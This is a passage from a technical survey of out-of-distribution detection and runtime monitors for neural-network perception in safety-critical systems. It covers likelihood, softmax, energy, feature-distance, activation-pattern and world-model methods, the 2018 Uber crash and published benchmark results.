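A generative model can give an image a high likelihood and still practically never generate anything like it. For example, Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers a high likelihood but does not produce them. A standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions shows how this is possible. Its density is highest at the centre, but the square of each coordinate averages 1, so the squared distance of a random draw from the centre averages 1,000. A typical draw is therefore about √1000 ≈ 31.6 from the centre, and nearly all draws are between 29 and 34 away. The density at the centre is about 10²¹⁷ times as high as at 31.6, but the region around the centre is so small that draws practically never land there.

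The typical set consists of the inputs whose surprisal is close to H, the average surprisal of draws from the distribution:

|−log₂ p(x) − H| ≤ ε

In the example, this is a thin shell with a radius of about 31.6. The centre is outside the shell because its surprisal is too low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed a test that flags inputs whose surprisal is either too high or too low. The test averages surprisal over a batch of inputs and uses held-out ordinary images to set ε.

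With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches, but only 1% of ordinary batches. Testing batches is of limited use to a monitor that has to judge each image as it arrives. The test also failed on CIFAR-100, flagging only about 20% of batches even when each held 150 images. With a model trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR images had almost the same range of surprisal as the faces, so no choice of ε could separate them.

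Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, dispute that the typical set explains the reversal. That explanation requires house numbers to be possible but very rare draws from the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images. They find this implausible, because nobody would expect a house number in a collection of animals and vehicles, however large. In their view, the true density for house numbers should be zero, and the model has estimated it wrongly.

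Their objection explains the data convincingly, but it doesn't refute the geometric argument. A model can assign high likelihoods to images it doesn't generate because those images lie outside its typical set, and estimation error explains why house numbers receive high likelihoods in the first place. This distinction matters for a monitor because a better generative model might correct the estimation error, but high density outside the typical set would remain a problem even with a perfect model.

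### Likelihood ratios, typicality and diffusion models

A likelihood ratio compares two generative models. Engineers train the first on ordinary inputs and the second on altered copies of them, which keep general properties such as smoothness but lose some of the content. The anomaly score is

s(x) = log p_altered(x) − log p(x)

Anything that raises both likelihoods equally cancels out. Another fix subtracts the size of the compressed image file from the surprisal, which is Maguire and colleagues' formula for surprise with a file compressor in place of the shortest possible description. A third, density of states estimation, measures several statistics of each input, including its likelihood, and flags inputs whose values are rare among ordinary inputs. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) includes this method in a benchmark on recordings of brain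 activity.

Newer methods for detecting atypical inputs use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in small steps. A diffusion model does this by learning the gradient of the log density, which is the direction and rate of its steepest increase at each point. *SCOPED* (2025) divides the squared length of this gradient by a measure of the density's curvature. For a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions, the result equals the squared distance from the centre divided by 1,000. It is about 1 for typical draws and 0 at the centre, so it can identify an atypical input without computing its likelihood. DiffPath, a related method, uses one pretrained diffusion model for many datasets.

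*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists AUROC figures for many of these methods, most of them from earlier work. The first dataset in each column is the normal one.

| Method | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | Faces vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood from a diffusion model | 0.091 | 0.521 | 0.814 |
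| Likelihood ratio | 0.064 | 0.520 | 0.323 |
| Typicality test | 0.870 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Density of states estimation | 0.955 | 0.571 | 0.949 |
| SCOPED | 0.814 | 0.477 | 0.925 |
| DiffPath | 0.910 | 0.590 | 0.998 |

Most of the repairs correct the reversal on house numbers, but the likelihood ratio does not. None of them does much better than guessing on CIFAR-100, which contains new classes in the same style of photograph. They seem to detect a change in the look of images much better than a change in content, such as an unknown object on a familiar road. One older generative method in the same comparison reached 0.830 on CIFAR-100, and a simple distance measure on features from a large pretrained image model reached 0.970.

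Speed also matters for a monitor that runs on every input. Computing an image's likelihood with a diffusion model takes 1,000 passes through the network, so monitoring a camera that delivers 30 images a second would take 30,000 passes a second. SCOPED needs two passes and two derivative calculations per image.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes the likelihood-based repairs for reducing a generative model to one or a few numbers, which discards most of the information in it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the more basic objection that p(x) is not the probability that x is OOD. That probability also depends on how likely x is under the distribution that produces the anomalies. In their example, normal inputs are centred on 0 and anomalies on 2, both with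 a standard deviation of 1. An exact model of the normal inputs gives an AUROC of about 0.86, while a wrong model, centred far to the left, gives about 0.92 because it treats every larger value as more unusual. If the anomalies were centred on −2 instead, the exact model would still score 0.86, but the wrong one would score only 0.08. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that any test that scores single inputs does no better than guessing on some anomalies. The builder of an input check therefore has to decide which anomalies it should catch.

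## Scoring the model's outputs and internal activations

A monitor can compute scores from the features, logits and probabilities that the model produces on the way to its prediction. Many of these scores need little extra computation because the model produces those values anyway. They also depend on how the particular model processes the input, whereas a check on the input alone gives the same result whichever model runs after it.

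### Softmax probability and energy

The simplest score is one minus the top probability:

s(x) = 1 − max_c p(class c)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the top probability to detect both wrong predictions and OOD inputs. The score separated wrong predictions from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.97 for handwritten digits, 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.87 for CIFAR-100. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the 2016 paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

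The top probability can rank predictions well even when it badly overstates the chance of being right. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave their digit classifier images of random noise, its average top probability was 91%. The AUROC was still 0.90, because most real digits got even higher probabilities. The ranking gets worse when the unusual inputs resemble the training data. When they ran a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper articles on blog posts, its average top probability was 93%, and the AUROC was only 0.61.

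*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a digit classifier that was given 10,000 pictures of clothing and assigned about 4,000 of them a top probability of at least 0.95. Temperature scaling, which here meant dividing every logit by 3 before applying softmax, made the probabilities less extreme. A threshold of 0.6 then rejected many of the clothing pictures while still accepting most digits.

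Temperature scaling cannot distinguish two inputs that have the same differences between their logits, since softmax depends only on those differences. Logits of (8, 2, 1) and (2, −4, −5) both give a top probability of 0.997, and dividing them by a temperature of 3 lowers both probabilities to 0.81.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level of the logits. The energy of an input is

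E(x) = −log Σ_c exp(z_c)

The largest logit usually contributes most of the sum. For (8, 2, 1) the logarithm of the sum is about 8.0, so the energy is −8.0, and for (2, −4, −5) the energy is −2.0. Higher energy means a more unusual input, so a monitor with a threshold of −5 would accept the first input and flag the second. The top probability misses the difference because of a subtraction:

−log(top probability) = log Σ_c exp(z_c) − (largest logit)

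This comes to 8.003 − 8 = 0.003 for the first input and 2.003 − 2 = 0.003 for the second.

Liu and colleagues tested energy on a CIFAR-10 classifier with six OOD datasets. Using energy instead of the top probability reduced the average FPR@95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on the house-number and texture datasets. Energy therefore helped much more at that one threshold than in ranking inputs overall. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the classifier to separate the energies of CIFAR-10 images from those of a second collection of images that stood in for anomalies. This cut FPR@95 to 3%, but it requires changing the model, and the benefit depends on how closely the stand-ins resemble later anomalies.

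Liu and colleagues argue that energy reflects how common an input is because training lowers the energy of training images. The usual training loss doesn't guarantee this, because it depends only on the probabilities, and adding the same number to every logit of an image changes its energy but not its probabilities. Energy therefore works only if the network happens to give familiar images higher logits, and some networks don't. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured an average AUROC of 0.576 for energy and 0.803 for the top probability on ConvNeXt-B, a classifier trained on the thousand classes of the ImageNet photo collection.

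### Distances between features

Logits keep only the information the model uses to choose between its classes. Distance scores use the features themselves, so they can respond to changes that hardly affect the logits.

Mahalanobis distance accounts for some features varying much more than others, which ordinary distance ignores. Suppose the training data have two uncorrelated features with mean zero and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The point (3, 0) is 3 units, or 1.5 standard deviations, from the mean. The point (0, 1.5) is only 1.5 units from the mean, but that is 3 standard deviations. The second point is therefore farther from the mean in Mahalanobis distance, though nearer in ordinary distance.

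For classifiers, *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together. If h(x) is the feature vector of input x, the score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

s(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The covariance matrix also lets the score detect unusual combinations of ordinary values. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan point out that checking each neuron in isolation would miss these. Suppose two features have mean 0 and variance 1 and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are each two standard deviations from the mean on both features. But (2, −2) breaks the usual pattern, so its Mahalanobis distance is 8.9, compared with 2.1 for (2, 2).

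In practice, Σ often has no inverse, as *Igeood* (2022) notes, because some combinations of features never vary in the training data. The usual substitute, the pseudo-inverse, ignores those combinations, so if an input differs from the training data in one of them, the difference adds nothing to the score, even though it may be the clearest sign of an anomaly. ViM, one of the methods reviewed in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026), measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data and combines this with the logits.

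The 2018 method also combines distances from several layers of the network. It needs both normal and OOD examples to learn how much weight to give each layer.

Mahalanobis distance also assumes that the features of each class form a single cluster around their mean. Suppose the class "boat" contains sailing boats and container ships, whose features form two separate clusters. The class mean then lies in the empty space between them. An input whose features match the mean gets a score of zero, even though no training image has features like it.

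Nearest-neighbour scores avoid this assumption. The method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) stores the features of the training images, after dividing each feature vector by its length. It does the same to the new input and measures the distance to the kth closest stored vector:

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, where z = h(x)/‖h(x)‖

An input between the two clusters of boats would get a high score, because no training image is close to it. But if k is 1, one mislabelled or corrupted training image is enough to make similar inputs look normal. A larger k prevents this but can cause false alarms for rare cases. If k is 50, a European road sign that appears in only ten training images will always be compared with at least one image of something else.

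Dividing by length also discards information. The feature vectors (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8), so the score is the same for a strong response and a weak one in the same direction. The main practical drawbacks are storage and search time. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, and storing 2,048 features for each takes roughly 10 gigabytes.

Pasarkar and Dieng propose a score that needs fewer computing resources and measures how much an input would add to the diversity of each class. If all the stored vectors of a class point in similar directions, another vector in the same direction adds almost no diversity, while one at right angles to them adds more. The fast version stores only the main direction of each class and the strength of that direction, then combines the results for the most probable classes. It performed about as well when they computed it from 1% of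 the training data, so it is practical when memory or access to the data is limited.

All of these distances depend on the network's features. If the network gives an unfamiliar object the same features as a familiar one, no distance between feature vectors can separate them.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble consists of several models trained for the same task, usually copies of one network that started from different random values. The copies tend to agree where the training data settle the answer and to differ where they don't. If H is the entropy of a set of probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, the disagreement is

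s(x) = H(average of the copies' probabilities) − average of the copies' H

If two copies both rate a case as ambiguous, giving 50% to each of two classes, the average is 50/50 with an entropy of 1 bit, each copy's entropy is also 1 bit, and the disagreement is 0. If one copy instead gives 90/10 and the other 10/90, the average is still 50/50, but each copy's entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits. The disagreement is also the Bayesian surprise an observer should expect from learning the correct label, if the observer starts out thinking each copy is equally likely to be the right model.

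Disagreement between copies also works for models that have no softmax probabilities. If the copies predict a position in an image, the monitor can measure the distance between their predictions. But five copies need about five times as much computation, which is a serious burden on a car or an aircraft. A variant runs one network several times, switching off randomly chosen units each time. This avoids training and storing copies but still requires several runs.

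The copies can also make the same mistake, because they learned from the same data. If a training set contains no dogs, all five may label a dog as a pedestrian. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, give this as a reason for additional monitoring, since the copies can agree on an input even when the model has failed to find the features it needs.

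### Reshaping activations

Some methods alter the features before computing a score. ReAct, from 2021, caps every feature at a limit taken from the training data, then recomputes the logits and the energy. It does this because OOD inputs tend to produce extremely high values in a few features, which can raise a logit enough to make the input look familiar.

For example, suppose a logit is the sum of three features, each capped at 2. An ordinary input has features (1.5, 2, 1.5), so its logit is 5 with or without the cap. An OOD input has features (9, 0.5, 0.5), so its logit is 10 without the cap, which is higher than the ordinary input's, but only 3 with it.

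Among later methods, DICE trims the weights that connect features to logits, while ASH trims the features and scales up what remains. SCALE, from 2024, scales the features without trimming any. It divides the sum of all features by the sum of the largest ones to get a ratio r, then multiplies every feature by exp(r). In a simplified example where the largest features are the top half, features of (3, 3, 2, 2) give r = 10/6 ≈ 1.67, so SCALE multiplies them by about 5.3. Features of (8, 1.5, 0.5, 0) have the same sum, but r is 10/9.5 ≈ 1.05, so the multiplier is only about 2.9. Inputs whose activity is concentrated in a few features therefore end up with smaller logits and higher energy.

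Kim and colleagues found that SCALE works well on some networks and fails on others. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, SCALE had an average AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.837 for plain energy. On SwinV2-B, a transformer, SCALE scored 0.512 and ASH 0.204, compared with 0.818 for the top probability.

The cause is that features in many transformers are spread around zero, so positive and negative values cancel. In ResNet-50 the features are never negative, because the last step before them is a ReLU. Features of (3, −3, 2, −1) add up to 1, while the larger half, 3 and 2, adds up to 5, so r is 1/5 = 0.2 and no longer measures how concentrated the activity is. Kim and colleagues use absolute values instead, which gives (3 + 3 + 2 + 1)/(3 + 3) = 1.5.

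Kim and colleagues then reduce the ratio when the evidence for the predicted class conflicts. The top logit is the sum of each feature's contribution, and some contributions are negative. If the contributions are +6, +3 and −1, the negative share of their total magnitude is 1/10. This share tends to be larger for OOD inputs. With both changes, the AUROC on SwinV2-B rose to 0.851, and the average over ten networks was 0.858, compared with 0.810 for the top probability. They acknowledge that methods based on feature distances still do better.

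*Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) uses information that earlier methods discard. A convolutional network produces a small grid of values for each feature and then averages the grid into one number, so a grid with one strong spot can have the same average as one with a weak response everywhere. Catalyst takes a statistic of each grid, such as its maximum or standard deviation, caps it, adds up the results and multiplies an existing confidence score by the total. Combined with ReAct on ResNet-50, it reduced the average FPR@95 for ImageNet from 31% to between 17% and 18%. The gain over SCALE was marginal when the OOD images resembled the training data, as with CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Catalyst also needs a network that averages such grids, and many vision transformers don't do this.

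### Remembering patterns and ranges

Researchers in formal methods, the field that uses mathematics to verify software, have built monitors that record which activations occurred in training and flag any others. The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) treats each ReLU neuron as on if its output is above zero and off otherwise. After training, engineers run the training images through the network again, and the monitor stores the on-off pattern of a layer near the output for each correctly classified image, grouped by class. In use, the monitor compares each new input's pattern with those stored for the predicted class.

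Exact matching is too strict, because 40 neurons have about a trillion possible patterns and most harmless ones never occur in training. So the monitor accepts any pattern within a chosen Hamming distance of a pattern seen in training. Hamming distance is the number of positions where two patterns differ. For example, 10110 and 10011 have a Hamming distance of 2 because they differ in the third and fifth positions.

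The table gives Cheng and colleagues' results for a digit classifier that misclassified 1.19% of its validation images. The last column is calculated from the other columns and this error rate.

| Differences allowed | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

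Allowing two differences makes an alarm three times as likely to be correct, but the monitor then misses about five in six errors. For traffic signs, Cheng and colleagues monitored only the stop-sign class. When they allowed three differences, more than half of the flagged images were misclassified.

Cheng and colleagues emphasize that every alarm means no correctly classified training image of that class produced a similar pattern. They expect this guarantee to make the monitor easier to certify than a statistical one. But it guarantees only that the pattern is new, and the model classified most of the flagged digits correctly.

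The original monitor stores its patterns in a compact logical structure that becomes impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so Cheng and colleagues suggest monitoring only the neurons that most affect the predicted class. Newer versions store the patterns as plain arrays and compare them in parallel on a graphics processor. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses several ranges of values for each neuron instead of just on and off, and keeps small disturbances from setting off alarms.

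Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, store boxes instead of patterns. A box gives a minimum and a maximum for every neuron in a layer. Engineers build the monitor in three steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and collect the feature vectors of the correctly classified ones, class by class.
2. Divide the vectors of each class into clusters, adding clusters until another one brings little improvement.
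3. Draw the smallest box that contains each cluster, by taking the lowest and highest value of every feature.

The monitor then handles each new input as follows:

1. Let the network predict a class and note the feature vector.
2. Check whether the vector lies inside any box of the predicted class.
3. Accept the prediction if it does, and raise an alarm otherwise.

In an example with two features, one class has the vectors (0.3, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.4, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). Its box runs from 0.3 to 0.52 on the first feature and from 0.45 to 0.51 on the second. The other class's box runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first feature and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. If the network predicts the first class for an input with the vector (0.02, 0.3), the monitor raises an alarm because the vector lies only in the other class's box.

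A box stores two numbers per neuron, regardless of the number of training images. On handwritten digits, the box monitor checked 10,000 images across four layers in about 2 seconds. The on-off pattern monitor took 17 seconds for one layer of 40 neurons and ran out of memory on a layer of 84.

The box monitor never flags a correctly classified image from its own training data. Henzinger and colleagues add that false alarms disappear once the boxes have converged, meaning that no further image of a known class would enlarge them. They simulated convergence by including the test images when building the boxes, which removes false alarms by construction. An engineer can't check whether the boxes have converged once the monitor is in use. For traffic signs, which had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, the researchers had to use coarser clusters and enlarge the boxes by 10%.

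Boxes also ignore how features vary together. With the two correlated features described earlier, a box from −3 to 3 on each would accept both (2, 2) and (2, −2). Henzinger and colleagues tried a tighter shape that also limits the sums and differences of pairs of features. It took 121 seconds instead of 2, and ordinary boxes in four layers still caught more new classes with fewer false alarms.

### RangeAD

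A box monitor raises an alarm when a single neuron is out of range. Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026), in *RangeAD*, count how many neurons are out of range and use the total as the anomaly score:

s(x) = number of neurons whose output lies outside their normal range

Engineers set each neuron's range from ordinary data, typically leaving out the lowest 1% and the highest 1% of values. Each neuron is then out of range for about 2% of ordinary inputs. If the monitor covers 2,000 neurons, an ordinary input puts about 40 of them out of range on average, well below the threshold of 200 that Hinkamp and colleagues used in one test.

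The RangeAD paper compares the method with 18 others on 12 tabular datasets. RangeAD's average AUROC was at least 0.79 with each of three classifier sizes, compared with 0.76 for the best other method, an autoencoder. RangeAD took about 2 milliseconds on average to score a test dataset. The next fastest method took 3.7 milliseconds, and the autoencoder took roughly 100 times as long as RangeAD. These times exclude the classifier's computation, which is fair only when the classifier has to run anyway.

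RangeAD also did well on images and sound. With an ImageNet classifier and photographs of space as anomalies, its AUROC was 0.96 or 0.91, depending on which of two sets of layers it used, while the autoencoder scored 0.19. With gunshots as anomalies among city sounds, RangeAD scored 0.91 and the autoencoder 0.80.

On the tabular data, RangeAD had a higher average AUROC than almost all its rivals even with an untrained network whose weights were random. Training improved the result, but much of the method's success evidently comes from recognizing unusual inputs, regardless of what the network has learned. This complicates Dario and colleagues' rule that any monitor using the model's features counts as an OMS monitor. RangeAD uses those features, but in these tests it worked largely as another input check. Hinkamp and colleagues did not test whether it catches wrong predictions on ordinary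 inputs.

### Checking that the relevant features are active

Valentin and colleagues' monitor for a landing system checks whether something familiar is missing. The system's network predicts the positions of the runway's four corners from a camera image, and other software uses them to estimate where the aircraft is. An error of more than two pixels can put that estimate hundreds of metres off. EASA's guidance asks for monitoring of a model's inputs, its outputs and its internal picture of the situation, and this monitor is aimed at the internal picture.

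The network, a vision transformer, divides each image into 256 patches and represents each patch by 384 numbers. A single number seldom has a clear meaning, but particular combinations may. Valentin and colleagues used an algorithm called K-SVD to find 512 such combinations, which they call atoms. A weighted sum of at most eight atoms approximates any patch well.

They then sorted the atoms into content and style. Their images came from four sources: a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite map services. They counted an atom as content if it was active about equally often in all four, because it probably responds to something the sources share, such as runway edges or threshold markings. They counted it as style if it was active mainly in one or two, because it probably responds to the colours or textures of those sources. By their measure, 82% of the network's reliance was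 on content atoms. For a second network, trained without a pretrained starting point, the share was 80% but the errors were much larger, so this share is a poor indicator of accuracy.

To check a prediction, the monitor averages the patches, giving the most weight to those that influenced the predicted corners, and finds which atoms are active in the result. It then computes a probability that the image is in scope:

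p(in scope) = σ(b + Σ_j β_j a_j)

Here a_j is 1 if atom j is active and 0 if not, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The constant b cannot be positive and the weights β_j cannot be negative, so p(in scope) is at most one half when no relevant atoms are active, and activating an atom never lowers it. The anomaly score is 1 − p(in scope). Engineers can see which atoms were missing, whereas with a distance or an ensemble they can see only that something is unusual.

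Valentin and colleagues cut two kinds of crop from the landing images, one containing the whole runway and one with all four runway corners outside the frame. They fitted the weights on 70% of the crops and tested on the rest. The monitor separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.96 using only 34 of the 512 atoms, and 78% of those were content atoms.

This is a good result for a simple and readable monitor, but the task was much easier than catching wrong predictions. The monitor had to recognize that the corners were missing, and it had learned from labelled examples of images without them. The network's median error on images with a runway was 1.9 pixels, but the mean was 4.4 because some predictions were far worse. Valentin and colleagues did not test whether the monitor flags those predictions, or compare it with a distance score or an ensemble on the same crops. They call their method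 out-of-model-scope detection, but they define scope by whether the relevant features are active, while Guérin and colleagues define it by whether the prediction is correct. A network can detect every edge of a runway and still misplace its corners, which would be in scope under the first definition but not the second.

How the atoms are sorted also depends on the four image sources. If all four show clear skies, an atom that responds to clear sky would count as content, and the monitor could treat good weather as evidence of a runway.

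## Comparing predictions with a learned model of the scene

The scores described so far are computed for each input separately. A car's sensors, however, detect the same object many times a second, along with the objects around it. An object's history and surroundings help show which predictions about it are plausible. A monitor can use this information through an expectation model, a separate model of what the system should observe or predict in a given context.

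### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. The software then kept changing its label for her:

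| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
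| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. Whenever the label changed, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the woman as a new object, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. It also never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

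The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned about false alarms, and relied on the operator to take over. She had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. The discarded history helps explain why the software detected the danger so late, but it is only part of the explanation for the crash.

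Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version and stated that it would have identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The newer version also contained other changes, so the replay doesn't show how much keeping the history would have helped on its own.

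The changing labels alone were a warning, since vehicles don't turn into bicycles. A monitor that compared each label with the previous ones could have raised an alarm seconds before the impact.

### A world model that predicts sensor readings

Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, use the crash to argue for a different design. They are computer scientists at SRI International, a research institute in California. Perception software normally works backwards from ambiguous sensor readings to the scene that caused them. They propose working forwards, as in predictive processing. The system maintains a world model, such as a list of nearby objects with their positions, speeds, types and likely intentions, and repeats four steps:

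1. Use the world model to predict what each sensor should report next.
2. Compare the prediction with the actual report.
3. If the difference is small, adjust the world model slightly.
4. If the difference is large, treat it as a surprise and look for the cause.

The first three steps resemble a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking quantities such as position and speed. Jha and colleagues extend the idea to objects' types and intentions.

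The system can also keep several candidate world models and favour the one with the smallest prediction errors. Suppose it is unsure whether an object is a cyclist riding along the lane at 5 metres per second or a pedestrian crossing at 1.4 metres per second. After half a second, the cyclist should be 2.5 metres farther along the road, and the pedestrian 0.7 metres to the side. If the sensors find the object 0.6 metres to the side and 0.1 metres farther along, the error is about 2.5 metres for the cyclist model and 0.14 metres for the pedestrian model. A few such readings would identify the object as a pedestrian even if the image classifier kept changing its label. This could have helped in Tempe if the designers had included pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

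Jha and colleagues expect predicting objects to work better than predicting individual pixels, since details such as colour rarely matter for safety. Predicting objects can also expose an obstacle that the object detector doesn't recognize. For example, an overturned truck hides the cars behind it, and their sudden disappearance is a surprise even if the detector misses the truck.

In a 2020 talk on the proposal, Jha and colleagues gave the example of a truck with a bicycle painted on its rear. A car follows the truck on a freeway, and the car's camera software correctly labels the truck. As the car gets closer, the software detects the painting and changes the label to "bicycle". The world model predicted a truck, so the error is large. A slower second level then applies the rule that bicycles are not allowed on freeways and concludes that the object is still a truck. Jha and colleagues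 justify the two levels on engineering grounds and note that the design happens to match dual-process theory.

They distinguish three possible responses to surprise: adjusting the sensors, the world model or the world. If only one sensor's readings differ from the prediction, the system can ignore that sensor for a few frames and rely on the others. If many sensors' readings differ, the world has probably changed in a way that the model did not predict, so the system should revise or rebuild the model. Adjusting the world means taking action, such as changing lanes into the shade of a truck when the sun dazzles a car's cameras.

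The second level is also meant to prevent surprises by adding "ghosts" to the world model, which are objects that might be present but out of sight, such as a car hidden behind a truck. Adding ghosts makes the world model more cautious, but the second level can also make it less cautious, contrary to what Jha and colleagues argue. In the painted bicycle example, the system removes a possibility when it decides that an apparent bicycle is really a truck. It relies on the rule that bicycles aren't allowed on freeways, but some freeways do allow them. The earlier frames, in which the camera software detected a truck in the same place, are better evidence than the rule.

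Salay and Czarnecki (2022), in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, propose a similar design in which low confidence can also trigger the slower check. If there is no time for that check, the car acts on a "credible set", the smallest group of labels whose probabilities add up to a required level. In their example, a classifier labels a person walking a bicycle as 55% cyclist, 40% pedestrian and 5% car. The 95% credible set is cyclist and pedestrian, so the car takes an action that is safe in either case. This works only if the probabilities are accurate and such an action exists.

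Jha and colleagues' 2020 paper presents a design and an argument for it. The paper contains no mathematics or case study, and so no evidence that the design catches errors.

### A two-layer monitor

In *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models* (2022), Roy, Cobb, Jha and colleagues built and tested a two-layer monitor based on the proposal. The first layer checks a prediction against the features behind it, and the second checks it against the other objects in the scene.

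Layer 1 computes two Mahalanobis distances. The first is between an input's features and the average features of the predicted class. The second is the same kind of distance for the attributions, which measure how much each feature contributed to the decision. The attributions come from integrated gradients, a method that moves the features gradually from a baseline (such as zero) to their actual values and records how much each one changes the score of the predicted class. The monitor raises an alarm if either distance exceeds the 95th percentile of its values in the training data, which happens for between 5% and 10% of ordinary inputs.

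Attributions don't always add information. Suppose the score is a logit equal to twice the first feature minus the second. If the features are 3 and 1, their attributions relative to a baseline of zero are 6 and −1. Each attribution is a feature multiplied by a fixed weight. Mahalanobis distance doesn't change under such rescaling, so the distance computed from the attributions would always equal the distance computed from the features. The attributions can help only if they explain a score that isn't linear in the features, such as the softmax probability.

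Roy and colleagues compared layer 1 with an earlier detector based on Mahalanobis distance. The FPR@95 values in the table are calculated from the share of OOD inputs they report as flagged.

| Normal vs OOD data | FPR@95, Mahalanobis | FPR@95, layer 1 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs house numbers (ResNet50) | 27.1% | 16.3% | 0.915 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-10 vs ImageNet (ResNet50) | 5.7% | 5.4% | 0.974 | 0.971 |
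| CIFAR-10 vs house numbers (WideResNet) | 14.1% | 13.1% | 0.972 | 0.945 |
| House numbers vs ImageNet (DenseNet) | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.999 | 0.983 |
| House numbers vs CIFAR-10 (DenseNet) | 3.0% | 6.5% | 0.989 | 0.967 |

Layer 1 had the lower FPR@95 in all three comparisons where CIFAR-10 was the normal data, though two of the differences were small. It did worse in both comparisons where house numbers were normal, and its AUROC was lower in four of the five comparisons. Layer 1 needs no OOD examples, which is a practical advantage, but these results don't show that attributions improve detection in general. All five comparisons measured whether the monitor detected OOD images, not whether it caught wrong predictions on normal images.

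One of the baseline figures cannot be right. In the first comparison, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.973 for softmax confidence, which would beat both methods. But at the threshold that flagged 5% of normal images, this baseline accepted 55.3% of the OOD ones. Every pair of a flagged normal image and an accepted OOD image is ranked incorrectly. These make up 5% × 55.3%, or about 2.8%, of all pairs of normal and OOD images, so the AUROC can be at most 0.972.

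Layer 2 treats a scene as a graph, in which each object is a node and edges connect related objects. It uses two neural networks. One predicts an object's label mainly from how the object looks. The other uses context, including the labels, positions and sizes of neighbouring objects. In training, the networks take turns learning from each other until the difference between their predictions stops changing. In use, the monitor holds the other labels fixed, computes how probable each label is given the rest, and adds up the results:

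s(scene) = −Σ_k log p(label k | the other objects)

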